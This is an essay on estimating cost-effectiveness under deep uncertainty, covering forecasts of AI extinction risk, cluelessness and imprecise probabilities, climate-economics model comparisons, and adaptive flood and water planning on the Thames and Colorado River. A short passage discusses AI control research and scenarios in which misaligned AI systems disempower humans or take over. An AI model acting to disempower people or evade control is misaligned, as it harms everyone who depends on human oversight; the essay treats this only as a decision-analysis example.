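Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency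 of large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds. With the other inputs to the simple cost-effectiveness formula fixed, even the middle half of the experts' estimates gives results from 20 to 960 lives per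 million dollars.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions could show whose forecasts to trust, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overstate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Both are scored with the logarithmic rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster needs to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one has a 95 percent chance of the higher score.

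The figure of a hundred million questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent, somewhat over a thousand will do. A test of that length is conceivable, but it wouldn't show that skill at predicting rare events in general carries over to AI catastrophe, so the objection seems right on that point.

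Publishing a number can also make a guess look like a measurement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk from AI at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times smaller.

They want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They find it more useful to forecast AI's economic effects or its performance on realistic tasks than to forecast catastrophe, because forecasters can build up a track record on such questions. They would rule out restrictions on AI development because they expect restrictions to increase the risk. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts of catastrophe, so their argument largely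 doesn't apply to a foundation choosing between grants.

The advice on restrictions is harder to defend than the criticism of forecasts. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't follow from anything about forecasting.

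Another reader noticed a problem that matters more for cost-effectiveness. The formula requires the probability of catastrophe if nobody funds the intervention. For an asteroid, that is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is unclear which of this work a forecaster should imagine them not doing.

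### Consequences that do not cancel out

Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. The delay changes which children they later conceive, and one of those children might be the ancestor of a dictator. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this should not worry us, because refusing to help could produce a dictator in the same way. The two possibilities therefore cancel out in expectation.

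She is more troubled by cases where there are reasons to think one action's indirect effects would be better than another's, different reasons to think they would be worse, and no agreed way to weigh those reasons. Evaluators of malaria nets, for example, count the children's lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, perhaps much longer, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The uncounted effects may be larger than the counted ones. AI safety research raises the same problem if it both makes systems safer and speeds up their development.

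DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, also considers outcomes that nobody has thought of, or has thought of only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which humans keep 1 percent of the reachable part. An analyst can add a category for everything else, but then has to put a value on it. The possibilities people have already imagined are also not a fair sample of the rest, since someone who likes to act may be quicker to think of ways that acting helps.

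The obvious reply is that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out too. DiGiovanni (2026) responds in *Cluelessness*, a later summary of his argument, that discovering a new way for an intervention to backfire should change one's opinion of what remains undiscovered. A Bayesian can agree and lower the estimate, but the dispute is over whether anyone could say by how much without making up the answer.

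### A set of probabilities

Imprecise probabilities can represent this kind of doubt. They describe a person's belief about an event as the set of all probabilities that the evidence does not rule out, instead of a single probability.

Take an intervention that saves 800 lives per million dollars if it works and costs four times as many if it backfires. With a probability q of backfire, its expected value is

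800 − 4,000q

Suppose an analyst can find no reason to prefer any value of q between 5 and 40 percent. The expected value then runs from 600 lives saved to 800 lost. (Treating the values as equally likely would be a further step. It would give an average q of 22.5 percent and an expected loss of 100 lives.)

By DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Funding the intervention is therefore neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two are not equally good either. If they were, adding a guaranteed 50 lives saved to the intervention would make funding it better. But the expected outcome would still range from 650 lives saved to 750 lost, so neither option would be better.

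The rule can still rank some interventions. If a second intervention has the same chance of backfiring but always saves 100 fewer lives, the first is better whatever q is, even though both ranges include zero. The rule is also very sensitive to the limits of the set of defensible values. The break-even value of q is 20 percent, so funding would beat doing nothing if the highest defensible value were 19 percent, but the two would be incomparable if it were 21 percent. DiGiovanni concedes that the precise values in his model are arbitrary too, and defends the model only as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind.

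Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position may do. Greaves considers a permissive rule, which allows both funding and not funding, and a strict one, which forbids both. She thinks neither explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. A third rule, under which there is no fact about whether funding is permissible, seems more promising to her.

DiGiovanni applies the approach to AI control, methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. His numbers, which he acknowledges are invented, rate what the future contains in each case, with higher numbers being better.

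| Whose values shape the future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have disempowered humans | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other outcome | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The two guesses differ in only one entry. The second makes a future run by benevolent humans worse than one run by rogue AI, which many people will find absurd, but the sign of the estimate changes well before that point. With everything else fixed, the benevolent future has to be worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one, for the estimate to be positive, because nearly half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to outcomes worth nothing.

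The values in the table matter to someone who cares impartially about the whole future. A funder who counts only the 8 billion people now alive can ignore most of these values, but still has to ask whether control research makes companies complacent, which is one of DiGiovanni's examples of how it could increase the risk.

### One long chain or several weak arguments

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes a way to choose between options without relying on a single figure. Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. In "sequence thinking", an analyst estimates the good each does per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for uncertainty. In his example, the analyst cuts the vaccine estimate to a quarter of its original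 value and the space estimate to 1/8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as large, and an analyst can easily reach that ratio by counting enough future people.

In Karnofsky's "cluster thinking", the calculation is one argument among several, which might include expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar projects. Each argument gets a weight based on how well founded it is, regardless of the size of its claim. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another therefore counts for no more than it would if the claimed ratio were 10. Model averaging, by contrast, multiplies a model's probability by the size of its result.

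His main reason is that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long argument. He cites an argument for having one's body frozen after death that depends on ten conditions, each with a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the final estimate is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Several weak arguments are unlikely to fail together if they are independent. He also thinks expert opinion and common-sense morality are decent guides to considerations that nobody has spelled out.

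Independent sources of evidence are hard to find in AI safety because expert surveys, forecasts and written models often come from the same fairly small community. Counting them separately can repeat the error of giving equal weights to near-copies of a model. DiGiovanni also objects that we need some reason to think a rule of thumb tracks the consequences in question. GiveWell can check its rules against the results of earlier health charities, but there are no averted AI catastrophes for checking rules about AI safety.

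Karnofsky still sees value in calculation. He thinks a written chain of calculations is easier to explain and criticise, and that the world needs more of them. He also thinks GiveWell's own estimates have probably done more good by raising new questions than by ranking charities.

### Which replies meet which argument

Defenders of single figures reply that a budget already implies one, or at least a limit on one. Anyone who funds the intervention with the 800-life benefit, instead of doing nothing, is acting as if the chance of backfire were below 20 percent. This reply has some force against Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice, because a government that leaves AI development unrestricted is also placing a bet, but it doesn't provide the public justification they ask for. It is weak against DiGiovanni, who accepts that everyone has to choose but denies that this gives anyone an impartial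 reason for the choice. Greaves leaves open a simpler Bayesian reply, that each person should just settle on a probability and stop feeling uneasy.

Another reply is that other people can correct a stated number. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answers Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful, including for policy. The student's career calculator was corrected this way when a reader spotted that 0.75 percent should have been 25. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome such checking, and they want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. But a reader can catch a misquoted forecast far more easily than a bad one, and nobody can correct an estimate for a possibility that nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published medians will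 become anchors for later forecasters, whose agreement would then look like evidence. Readers can correct a range as easily as a single number, so the reply supports writing numbers down but doesn't show that there should be only one.

The objection that refusing to compare leaves people without guidance doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who give plenty. It applies most strongly to DiGiovanni, who concludes that impartial concern for all consequences never justifies preferring one action to another, even when one of them is distributing malaria nets. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) likens the worry about cluelessness to radical scepticism, which sets a standard of proof that almost no belief can meet. Greaves herself noticed that choosing a degree or giving up caffeine also involves conflicting reasons with no agreed weights, and few people find those choices paralysing.

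DiGiovanni answers that people understand everyday choices well enough that the gaps in their knowledge do not reverse the decision, but that the far future is too unfamiliar for this to hold. He adds that honesty and compassion can still guide someone who has no idea which action is best for the universe. Those values may be enough for a person deciding how to live, but they would not help a funder choose between two AI safety proposals that were both honest and compassionate. On this view, the funder could choose only if one proposal did better under every probability in the set.

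## Which uncertainty matters more: evidence from climate economics

Defenders of sampling expect most of the spread in results to come from a model's inputs, while critics who start with structure expect much of it to come from the model's form. Climate economists have enough models to measure who is right, at least in their own field. Much of their work concerns the social cost of carbon, the value in today's money of all the future harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to judge how much a cut in emissions is worth.

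### Six models with the same three inputs

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, compared six integrated assessment models. The models differ greatly in size. DICE has 25 equations and treats the world as a single economy, while IGSM joins a full climate simulation to an economy with 16 regions. The team varied three inputs that all six models could accept: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

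Because the larger models are too slow to run a million times, each modelling group ran its model for all 125 combinations of five values of each of three inputs. The team fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results, drew a million values of each input from distributions shared by all the models, and put them through the formulas. The table shows how much of the total spread came from differences between the models' average results. The team reported the ratio of standard deviations, and squaring it gives the share of variance.

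| Result | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance due to choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| World output in 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Temperature in 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions in 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damage in 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

Inputs mattered more than the choice of model for everything except the social cost of carbon. Gillingham and colleagues therefore warned against treating the spread of several models' best guesses as a measure of the total uncertainty, as analysts often do. For temperature in 2100, the standard deviation is 0.26°C across those guesses but 0.95°C when the inputs vary too.

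The shares of variance depend on how wide the input distributions are. Growth in output per person had the largest effect on most results, and its distribution came from a survey that 13 economists completed. If all three distributions were half as wide and the models stayed the same, the choice of model would account for roughly a quarter of the variance in temperature instead of 7 percent.

The models' projections may also be more similar than they should be. At their standard settings, all six project warming of 3.75 to 4.25°C by 2100. Gillingham and colleagues think this is probably because modellers have compared results over the years and revised their models to match. The models differ much more in how they respond to a change in an input. An extra degree of climate sensitivity raises the temperature in 2100 by two and a half times as much in some models as in others. This split counts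 only differences between the models' averages as structural, so it attributes these differences in response to the inputs.

### The published estimates

In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) instead collected other researchers' published estimates, 1,823 in all, from 147 studies dated 2000 to 2020. The median social cost of carbon was $39 a ton, but a few very high estimates raised the mean to $132, even after the team trimmed the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end.

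For each estimate, they recorded the discount rate, the underlying model, and whether the researchers had made any of nine changes to the standard form. In the standard form, heat lowers output in a given year but does no lasting harm to growth. One change assumes that heat lowers the growth rate instead, so the losses build up over decades. Another gives more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person than to one lost by a rich person, which more than doubles the estimate on average.

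| Source of variation | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Choice of model, and methods that allow for model uncertainty | 24% |
| Lasting damage to growth | 13% |
| Representation of the climate and carbon cycle | 7% |
| Damage-function parameters | 6% |
| Everything else | about 25% |

Discounting and the damage-function parameters together explain only 35 percent, including 4 points for a related input, how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Most of the rest comes from the form of the model, though the largest single item is still an input, discounting.

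These shares describe what researchers chose to vary, which may differ from what is most uncertain. Moore and colleagues removed each study's own average before splitting the variance, so the shares mostly reflect comparisons within individual studies. The usual study takes a simple model, changes one or two features of its structure, and reports the effect, so the literature contains a lot of structural variation. The categories are also a little blurred, because the one for the climate and carbon cycle includes climate sensitivity, which Gillingham and colleagues treated as an input.

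### Reweighting by expert opinion

Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies. The 48 who answered in full guessed that the average published estimate was $60 a ton, but their own best estimates averaged $142. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to features of model form that the literature seldom includes.

The team then used the survey to reweight the literature. They converted the answers about each of the nine changes into a probability that a good model would include it. These probabilities averaged between 58 and 69 percent, while the same features appear in between 2 and 23 percent of published estimates. They took discount rates from an earlier survey of experts, whose average was 2.3 percent a year, compared with 3.4 percent in the literature. Finally, they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees,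 to predict an estimate from its features, and applied it to the mix of features the experts preferred.

The result was a mean of $283 a ton, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $32 to $874. Some of the increase comes from lower discount rates and favouring recent studies. With everything else fixed, making all nine changes instead of none raises the random forest's mean from $186 to $367.

This is a kind of model averaging in which the weights come from expert opinion because the data could not provide them. It relies on some large assumptions. Respondents were asked whether including a feature makes an estimate better, and agreeing that it does is not the same as giving the feature a 65 percent chance of being right. They were also judging features that they or their colleagues had introduced. Some combinations of features have never appeared in a published model, so the random forest has no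 data on how they interact.

The reweighting method also matters. When Moore and colleagues combined the survey weights with regression coefficients instead of a random forest, the mean was $633. The regression is worse at handling interactions and uncertain inputs, which is a reason to prefer the random forest's $283, but a twofold difference between two ways of using the same survey is still important.

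### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that inputs matter more than the choice of model because this held for most of the results they measured. But for the social cost of carbon, the only result Moore and colleagues studied, Gillingham and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered more.

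The results may differ because modellers can check a temperature projection against past temperatures, and many start from the same population forecasts, but to calculate the social cost of carbon they also have to put a price on warming that nobody has yet experienced. Only three of the six models estimate this cost. Their medians were $18 for DICE, $15 for WITCH and $2 for FUND, which has a much lower damage function.

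The 64 percent share for model choice may still be too high, because Gillingham and colleagues left out the inputs that matter most to this result. They did not vary the damage-function parameters, since half the models had no damage function, and they did not vary the discount rate. They mention a US government estimate that falls from $41 a ton at a 3 percent discount rate to $13 at 5 percent. On the other hand, three models cover far fewer forms than 147 studies do, which would make the share too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

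Inputs can matter a great deal even for the social cost of carbon. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) kept DICE's economic component, replaced its climate component with a newer one, and varied only the climate inputs. In a scenario where warming temporarily exceeds 1.5°C, the social cost of carbon varied by a factor of five.

In energy system models, too, which uncertainty matters more depends on what the analyst measures. PBL's *The importance of understanding differences in climate policy scenario outcomes*, a summary from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, reports that meeting the Paris climate goals requires a large fall in fossil fuel use in all the models, but that the mix of renewable sources replacing it differs between them. Khourdajie's *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model* likewise finds that variation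 in hydro, solar and wind power comes largely from differences between models.

### A field with few models

A cost-effectiveness estimate for AI safety is more like the social cost of carbon than a temperature forecast. It puts a value on the effect of one more dollar, as the social cost of carbon does for one more ton of emissions. Two models can give similar estimates of the total risk but different estimates of how much an extra dollar changes it, much as the climate models give similar results at their standard settings but respond differently to a change.

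The AI examples fit this pattern so far. Switching between Carlsmith's and Soares's inputs changed the estimate of total risk far more than replacing the chain with a race did. But replacing Jones's smooth curve with a threshold could double the best level of spending or reduce it to zero. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that analysts should worry more about a model's form when comparing grants than when estimating the total risk.

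A proper measurement would need many more models than AI safety has, and even climate economics may not have enough. Tol's *Meta-emulation* (2025) uses 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 446 papers, several times as many as Moore and colleagues use. Tol agrees that their structural assumptions are important, but doubts there are enough observations to estimate each one's effect with confidence. He limits his analysis to three numerical assumptions, two about discounting and one about the damage from 2.5°C of warming.

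A handful of published models gives a poor estimate of structural uncertainty. Even if three models were independent draws from a bell curve of all reasonable models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true spread would run from about half the measured spread to more than six times it. Real models are not independent. If several AI risk models share the form of Carlsmith's chain, the measured structural uncertainty will be close to zero because nobody has published anything else. An analyst would learn more by building one deliberately different model and checking whether the preferred grant changes.

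### Two decision rules on a hundred models

Rennels and colleagues compared minimax regret with equal weights to study how quickly a government should cut emissions, which a split of the variance does not show. Their 100 models are every combination of five pathways for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five damage functions.

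The best policy depends heavily on the model. Under the most demanding model, net carbon dioxide emissions should reach zero in 2040. For about 80 percent of the models the best date is after 2050, and for 30 percent it is after 2100. Switching the decision rule from equal weights on all models to minimax regret brings the date forward by nearly thirty years, to 2050. The choice of rule therefore matters less than the choice of model would if a government trusted only one model.

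Minimax regret leads to early cuts because emitting too much carbon can cause much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more than the ideal amount causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, which gives a planner who uses equal weights a reason to cut early too. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. Minimax regret depends only on the worst cases, so this larger ratio pushes it further toward early cuts.

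Early cuts mainly protect against extreme warming. Under the minimax policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the candidate policies, the average is 2.6°C and the maximum is 5°C. Each model's figure is an average over its uncertain inputs, so some values of those inputs could produce more warming.

### How much depends on the list of models

The highest regrets come from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. Only one of the five damage functions works this way, a widely cited one that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel published in 2015. It appears in 20 of the 100 models. Since minimax regret depends on the worst case, that function may determine the result. Rennels and colleagues found that early cuts were still the robust choice at a higher discount rate, but they did not test the result without this function.

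The evidence for any particular function of this kind is weak. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, estimated 800 plausible versions of the link between temperature and output. Many predicted held-back data equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. Among the best-performing versions with lasting effects on growth, the 95 percent interval for 2100 ran from a loss of 84 percent of GDP to a gain of 359 percent. Rennels and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the strength of the growth effect, but they averaged over it before calculating regret, so the favourable cases never appear as separate models. If the list of models included one with large gains from warming, cutting emissions too fast would also cause large regrets.

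Rennels and colleagues also had to alter the function to make it usable over centuries. In its original form, cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia eventually gain thousands of times their normal GDP from warming. They capped the gain at 500 percent, while earlier researchers had capped it at 100 percent. The lower cap would remove more of the gains from warming and so strengthen the case for early cuts.

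The list also covers damage more thoroughly than cost. All 100 models use essentially the same function for the cost of cutting emissions, in two versions that differ in when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. Rennels and colleagues found few other cost functions that would fit their framework. A planner using this list can discover that warming is much worse than expected, but is less likely to discover that rapid cuts are much more expensive than expected. The list also misses some of the uncertainty about damage, because it leaves out most tipping points, thresholds beyond which a part of the climate changes abruptly.

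How researchers separate a model's form from its inputs also affects the result. Rennels and colleagues treated the five pathways for population and growth as part of a model's form. Gillingham and colleagues treated population and growth as inputs, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* puts such pathways in a separate category, scenario uncertainty. If Rennels and colleagues had given the pathways probabilities and averaged over them, they would have had 20 models instead of 100. The largest regret for any given policy could not have risen, because a bad pathway would no longer count as a worst case of its own. A different policy might then have come out best.

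## The record in climate adaptation and water planning

Rennels and colleagues compared decision rules on paper, but flood and water agencies have used deep-uncertainty methods to write real plans, some of which are old enough to have been reviewed several times. The fact that an agency adopted the methods is weak evidence that they work, since it may only reflect good marketing by consultants. The evidence is stronger if the methods led the agency to choose something it would otherwise have rejected, and stronger still if that choice turned out better than the alternative would have.

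It is hard to show that robust policies lead to better outcomes, because much of their benefit comes in futures that seldom happen. Suppose a robust plan costs 1 unit more than the usual plan in 90 percent of futures and saves 20 units in the other 10 percent. It saves 1.1 units on average, yet about nine in ten of the agencies that adopt it will have spent more than they would have under the usual plan. A handful of cases therefore can't show whether such plans are worthwhile.

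### A changed plan in California

The clearest example of a changed choice is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Californian water agency. In 2005 it planned to raise its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent, without considering climate change. Two years later RAND began testing the plan in 200 simulated futures. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, meaning that the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. A check every five years greatly reduced the number of high-cost futures.

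Three of six uncertain inputs explained the failures, and only in combination: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 percent in the share that soaks into the aquifers, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than expected. After comparing six alternatives, the agency added regular checks to its plan, along with early work on recycling and storing surplus water. According to Lempert and colleagues, the revised plan failed in 25 futures. A larger package would have prevented almost all the failures but was harder to carry out.

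This is RAND's account of its own work, and the 25 failures are a count of simulated futures. The comparison also favours the method because the 2005 plan ignored climate change. An ordinary analysis that included it might have led the agency to make the same changes.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* provides a fairer comparison by applying Robust Decision Making and a full probabilistic analysis to the same investment decision at the Port of Los Angeles. The two methods led to similar recommendations. Robust Decision Making also showed the port which uncertainties deserved more research, by working backwards from the conditions in which the investment would pass a cost-benefit test. In other studies the two methods have led to considerably different strategies, so their agreement at the port may not be typical.

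### The Thames

Thames Estuary 2100 is a plan to protect London and towns further down the Thames from tidal floods until the end of the century. The government approved it in 2012. According to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a review by England's Environment Agency, the plan protects 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property. Research for the plan found that the sea would probably rise by 20 to 90 centimetres over the century, according to the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb. The planners based their schedule on 90 centimetres but made sure they could adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

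The schedule depends on how often the Agency has to close the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates at Woolwich in east London. Operators closed it only four times during the 1980s, but the count rose to 35 in the following decade and to 75 in the one after that. In 2013–14 they closed it 50 times, the Agency's yearly limit according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, so the gates may become less reliable. Higher walls upstream let operators leave the gates open on more high tides, so the Agency plans to raise the walls first. This gives it more time to decide whether to upgrade the barrier, build a new one elsewhere, or store floodwater.

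Staff check indicators such as population and the condition of the defences every five years and update the plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out. By 2021 sea level rise in the estuary had sped up. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) projected a rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100 under a high scenario. The changes below come from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

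| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for raising defences downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Deadline for choosing what follows the present barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Leading options | Upgrade at Woolwich, or a new barrier at Long Reach | All options open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach |

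The planners used Monte Carlo sampling to forecast barrier closures, with sea level, tidal cycles and storm surges among the inputs. The forecasts helped them reset the deadline for raising defences. An adaptive plan can therefore rely on sampling to decide when to act, even though advocates of adaptive planning and of sampling often present the two as rivals.

Sea level doesn't explain every change in the table. The Agency brought forward the choice of a long-term option to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It reopened the list of options because a new economic review found that their costs and benefits were much closer together than before. The second change is good evidence for keeping options open, since an early commitment to either favourite would have relied on an advantage that later shrank. But few agencies, whatever their method, would have committed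 in 2012 to works they needed by 2070.

Recent news about the Thames suggests that an agency can monitor the right indicators, read them correctly and still act too late. In August 2026 the Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* collection. That month the Financial Times reported that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), which would mean 2050 instead of 2070. The 2023 schedule allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so the Agency should have chosen in 2020. Even if it could do the work in 20 years, it would have to choose by 2030, the date by which it had planned only to reassess the options.

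### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to more than 40 million people in the western United States, under a compact based on a bad forecast. The negotiators gave the river's upper and lower basins 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year each. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres.) They relied on an estimated average inflow of about 18 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 1921. From 2000 to 2024 the average was 12.9 million, slightly less than the 13.1 million that people and evaporation have recently removed each year.

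The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams on the Colorado River, used Robust Decision Making with RAND in a 2012 study of the basin's water supply and demand. It turned to deep-uncertainty methods again when it needed rules to replace those expiring at the end of 2026. Its scientists expect the river to get drier but don't know by how much or how fast, and they found no scientific consensus on how likely any given sequence of flows is. So they tested whether each policy would perform acceptably across a broad range of flows, without assigning them probabilities.

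The draft analysis, released in January 2026, covers 1,200 possible futures in 1,600 pages, according to McNeece (2026), in *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*. Particle News' *US outlines five Colorado River options* lists the policies it compared:

- No new action
- Basic coordination between the reservoirs
- A storage strategy informed by proposals from tribes and other groups
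- Maximum flexibility in operating the reservoirs
- A "supply driven" approach, which bases operations on a percentage of the river's natural flow

The final version of the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) includes five separate sensitivity analyses of assumptions such as demand in the upper basin and deliveries to Mexico. As with Jones's one-at-a-time tests, changing such assumptions separately can miss a failure that occurs only when two of them change together.

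The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) gives two reasons for studying many alternatives: to inform officials and the public about the trade-offs, and to analyse the elements from which officials might later build operating rules. The agency did not present the exercise as a search for a single best policy, which is consistent with Helgeson's observation that applied methods for deep uncertainty often involve no decision rule.

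In July 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation published its choice, a framework that runs until 2036. According to the bureau's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), officials can release between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, the upper of the two main reservoirs. They may cut deliveries to the lower basin by up to 3 million acre-feet, or 40 percent of its share under the compact. Within those limits, the government expects to write new operating guidelines every two years unless the states agree on something longer. *Colorado River Operations After 2026* (Racz, Herder and Buchwalter, 2026) advises water users to expect a wider range of operations and more frequent planning decisions.

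Reclamation's framework fixes the limits and the timetable and leaves much of the choice between those limits to later guidelines. That flexibility alone does not make it an adaptive plan in the RAND sense, which needs triggers set in advance. It protects the agency from committing to a bad forecast, but a city deciding whether to build a desalination plant still doesn't know how much river water it will get.

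According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), officials signed the Colorado River framework and the guidelines for 2027 and 2028 on August 21, with both main reservoirs at record lows in the preceding weeks. Hager (2026) reported in *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona* that the cuts fall on Arizona, California and Nevada, and that the Phoenix and Tucson areas lose the most. By December, talks between the states had failed and Nevada had gone to court, joined by Arizona. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts natural flow over the last seven years at 32 percent below the twentieth-century average.

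The Colorado River case is strong evidence of adoption, but it is harder to tell whether the analysis changed the decision. An agency with nearly empty reservoirs and no agreement among the states might have chosen short-term guidelines anyway. The states were also bargaining over who would give up water, and people can accept the same 1,200 futures and still disagree about that. This counts against one of the main claims for these methods, Lempert and colleagues' argument that testing plans against many futures can help people with different expectations agree on what to do.

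### Experiments on users

Experiments can compare choices made with and without a decision aid, while planning for a single river does not allow that comparison. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. All of them used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies. One group's version presented the uncertainty as forecasts with best-estimate probabilities, and the other's as alternative scenarios.

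Participants who saw scenarios explored the strategies in much the same way as those who saw forecasts, but they significantly more often picked strategies that performed well over the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

This shows that the way an analyst presents uncertainty can change a choice, but not that the new choice is better. Columbia University's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, equates finding "the successful adaptive strategy" with making the "right" decision, but whether the two are the same is in dispute. Suppose a small catch quota yields 6 units in every future, while a larger one yields 10 in nine futures out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The small quota is more robust, but the larger one averages 9. If the probabilities are sound and the fishery can survive a bad year, a tool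 that leads people to choose the small quota makes them worse off. If nobody can defend the probabilities, or the larger quota would permanently destroy the fishery in the tenth future, the extra attention to bad cases may help them choose better.

Earlier experiments provide little more evidence. Phadnis and colleagues (2017) searched for tests of whether scenario planning, an older and less mathematical relative of these methods, affects managers' judgement. They found three, all on students. Two measured confidence and had opposite results. In the third, scenarios made participants less sensitive to how the experimenters framed a problem and led them to rate their own decisions more highly. These ratings are especially weak evidence because people may well rate a decision more highly after working harder on it.

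### How often planners use the methods

Published case studies make these methods look more widely used than they are. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 infrastructure cases, three-quarters of them about water. About 80 percent were demonstrations or research projects with no designated decision maker. The review did not trace whether any of these later influenced a decision, so the share with some practical effect could be higher than about 20 percent.

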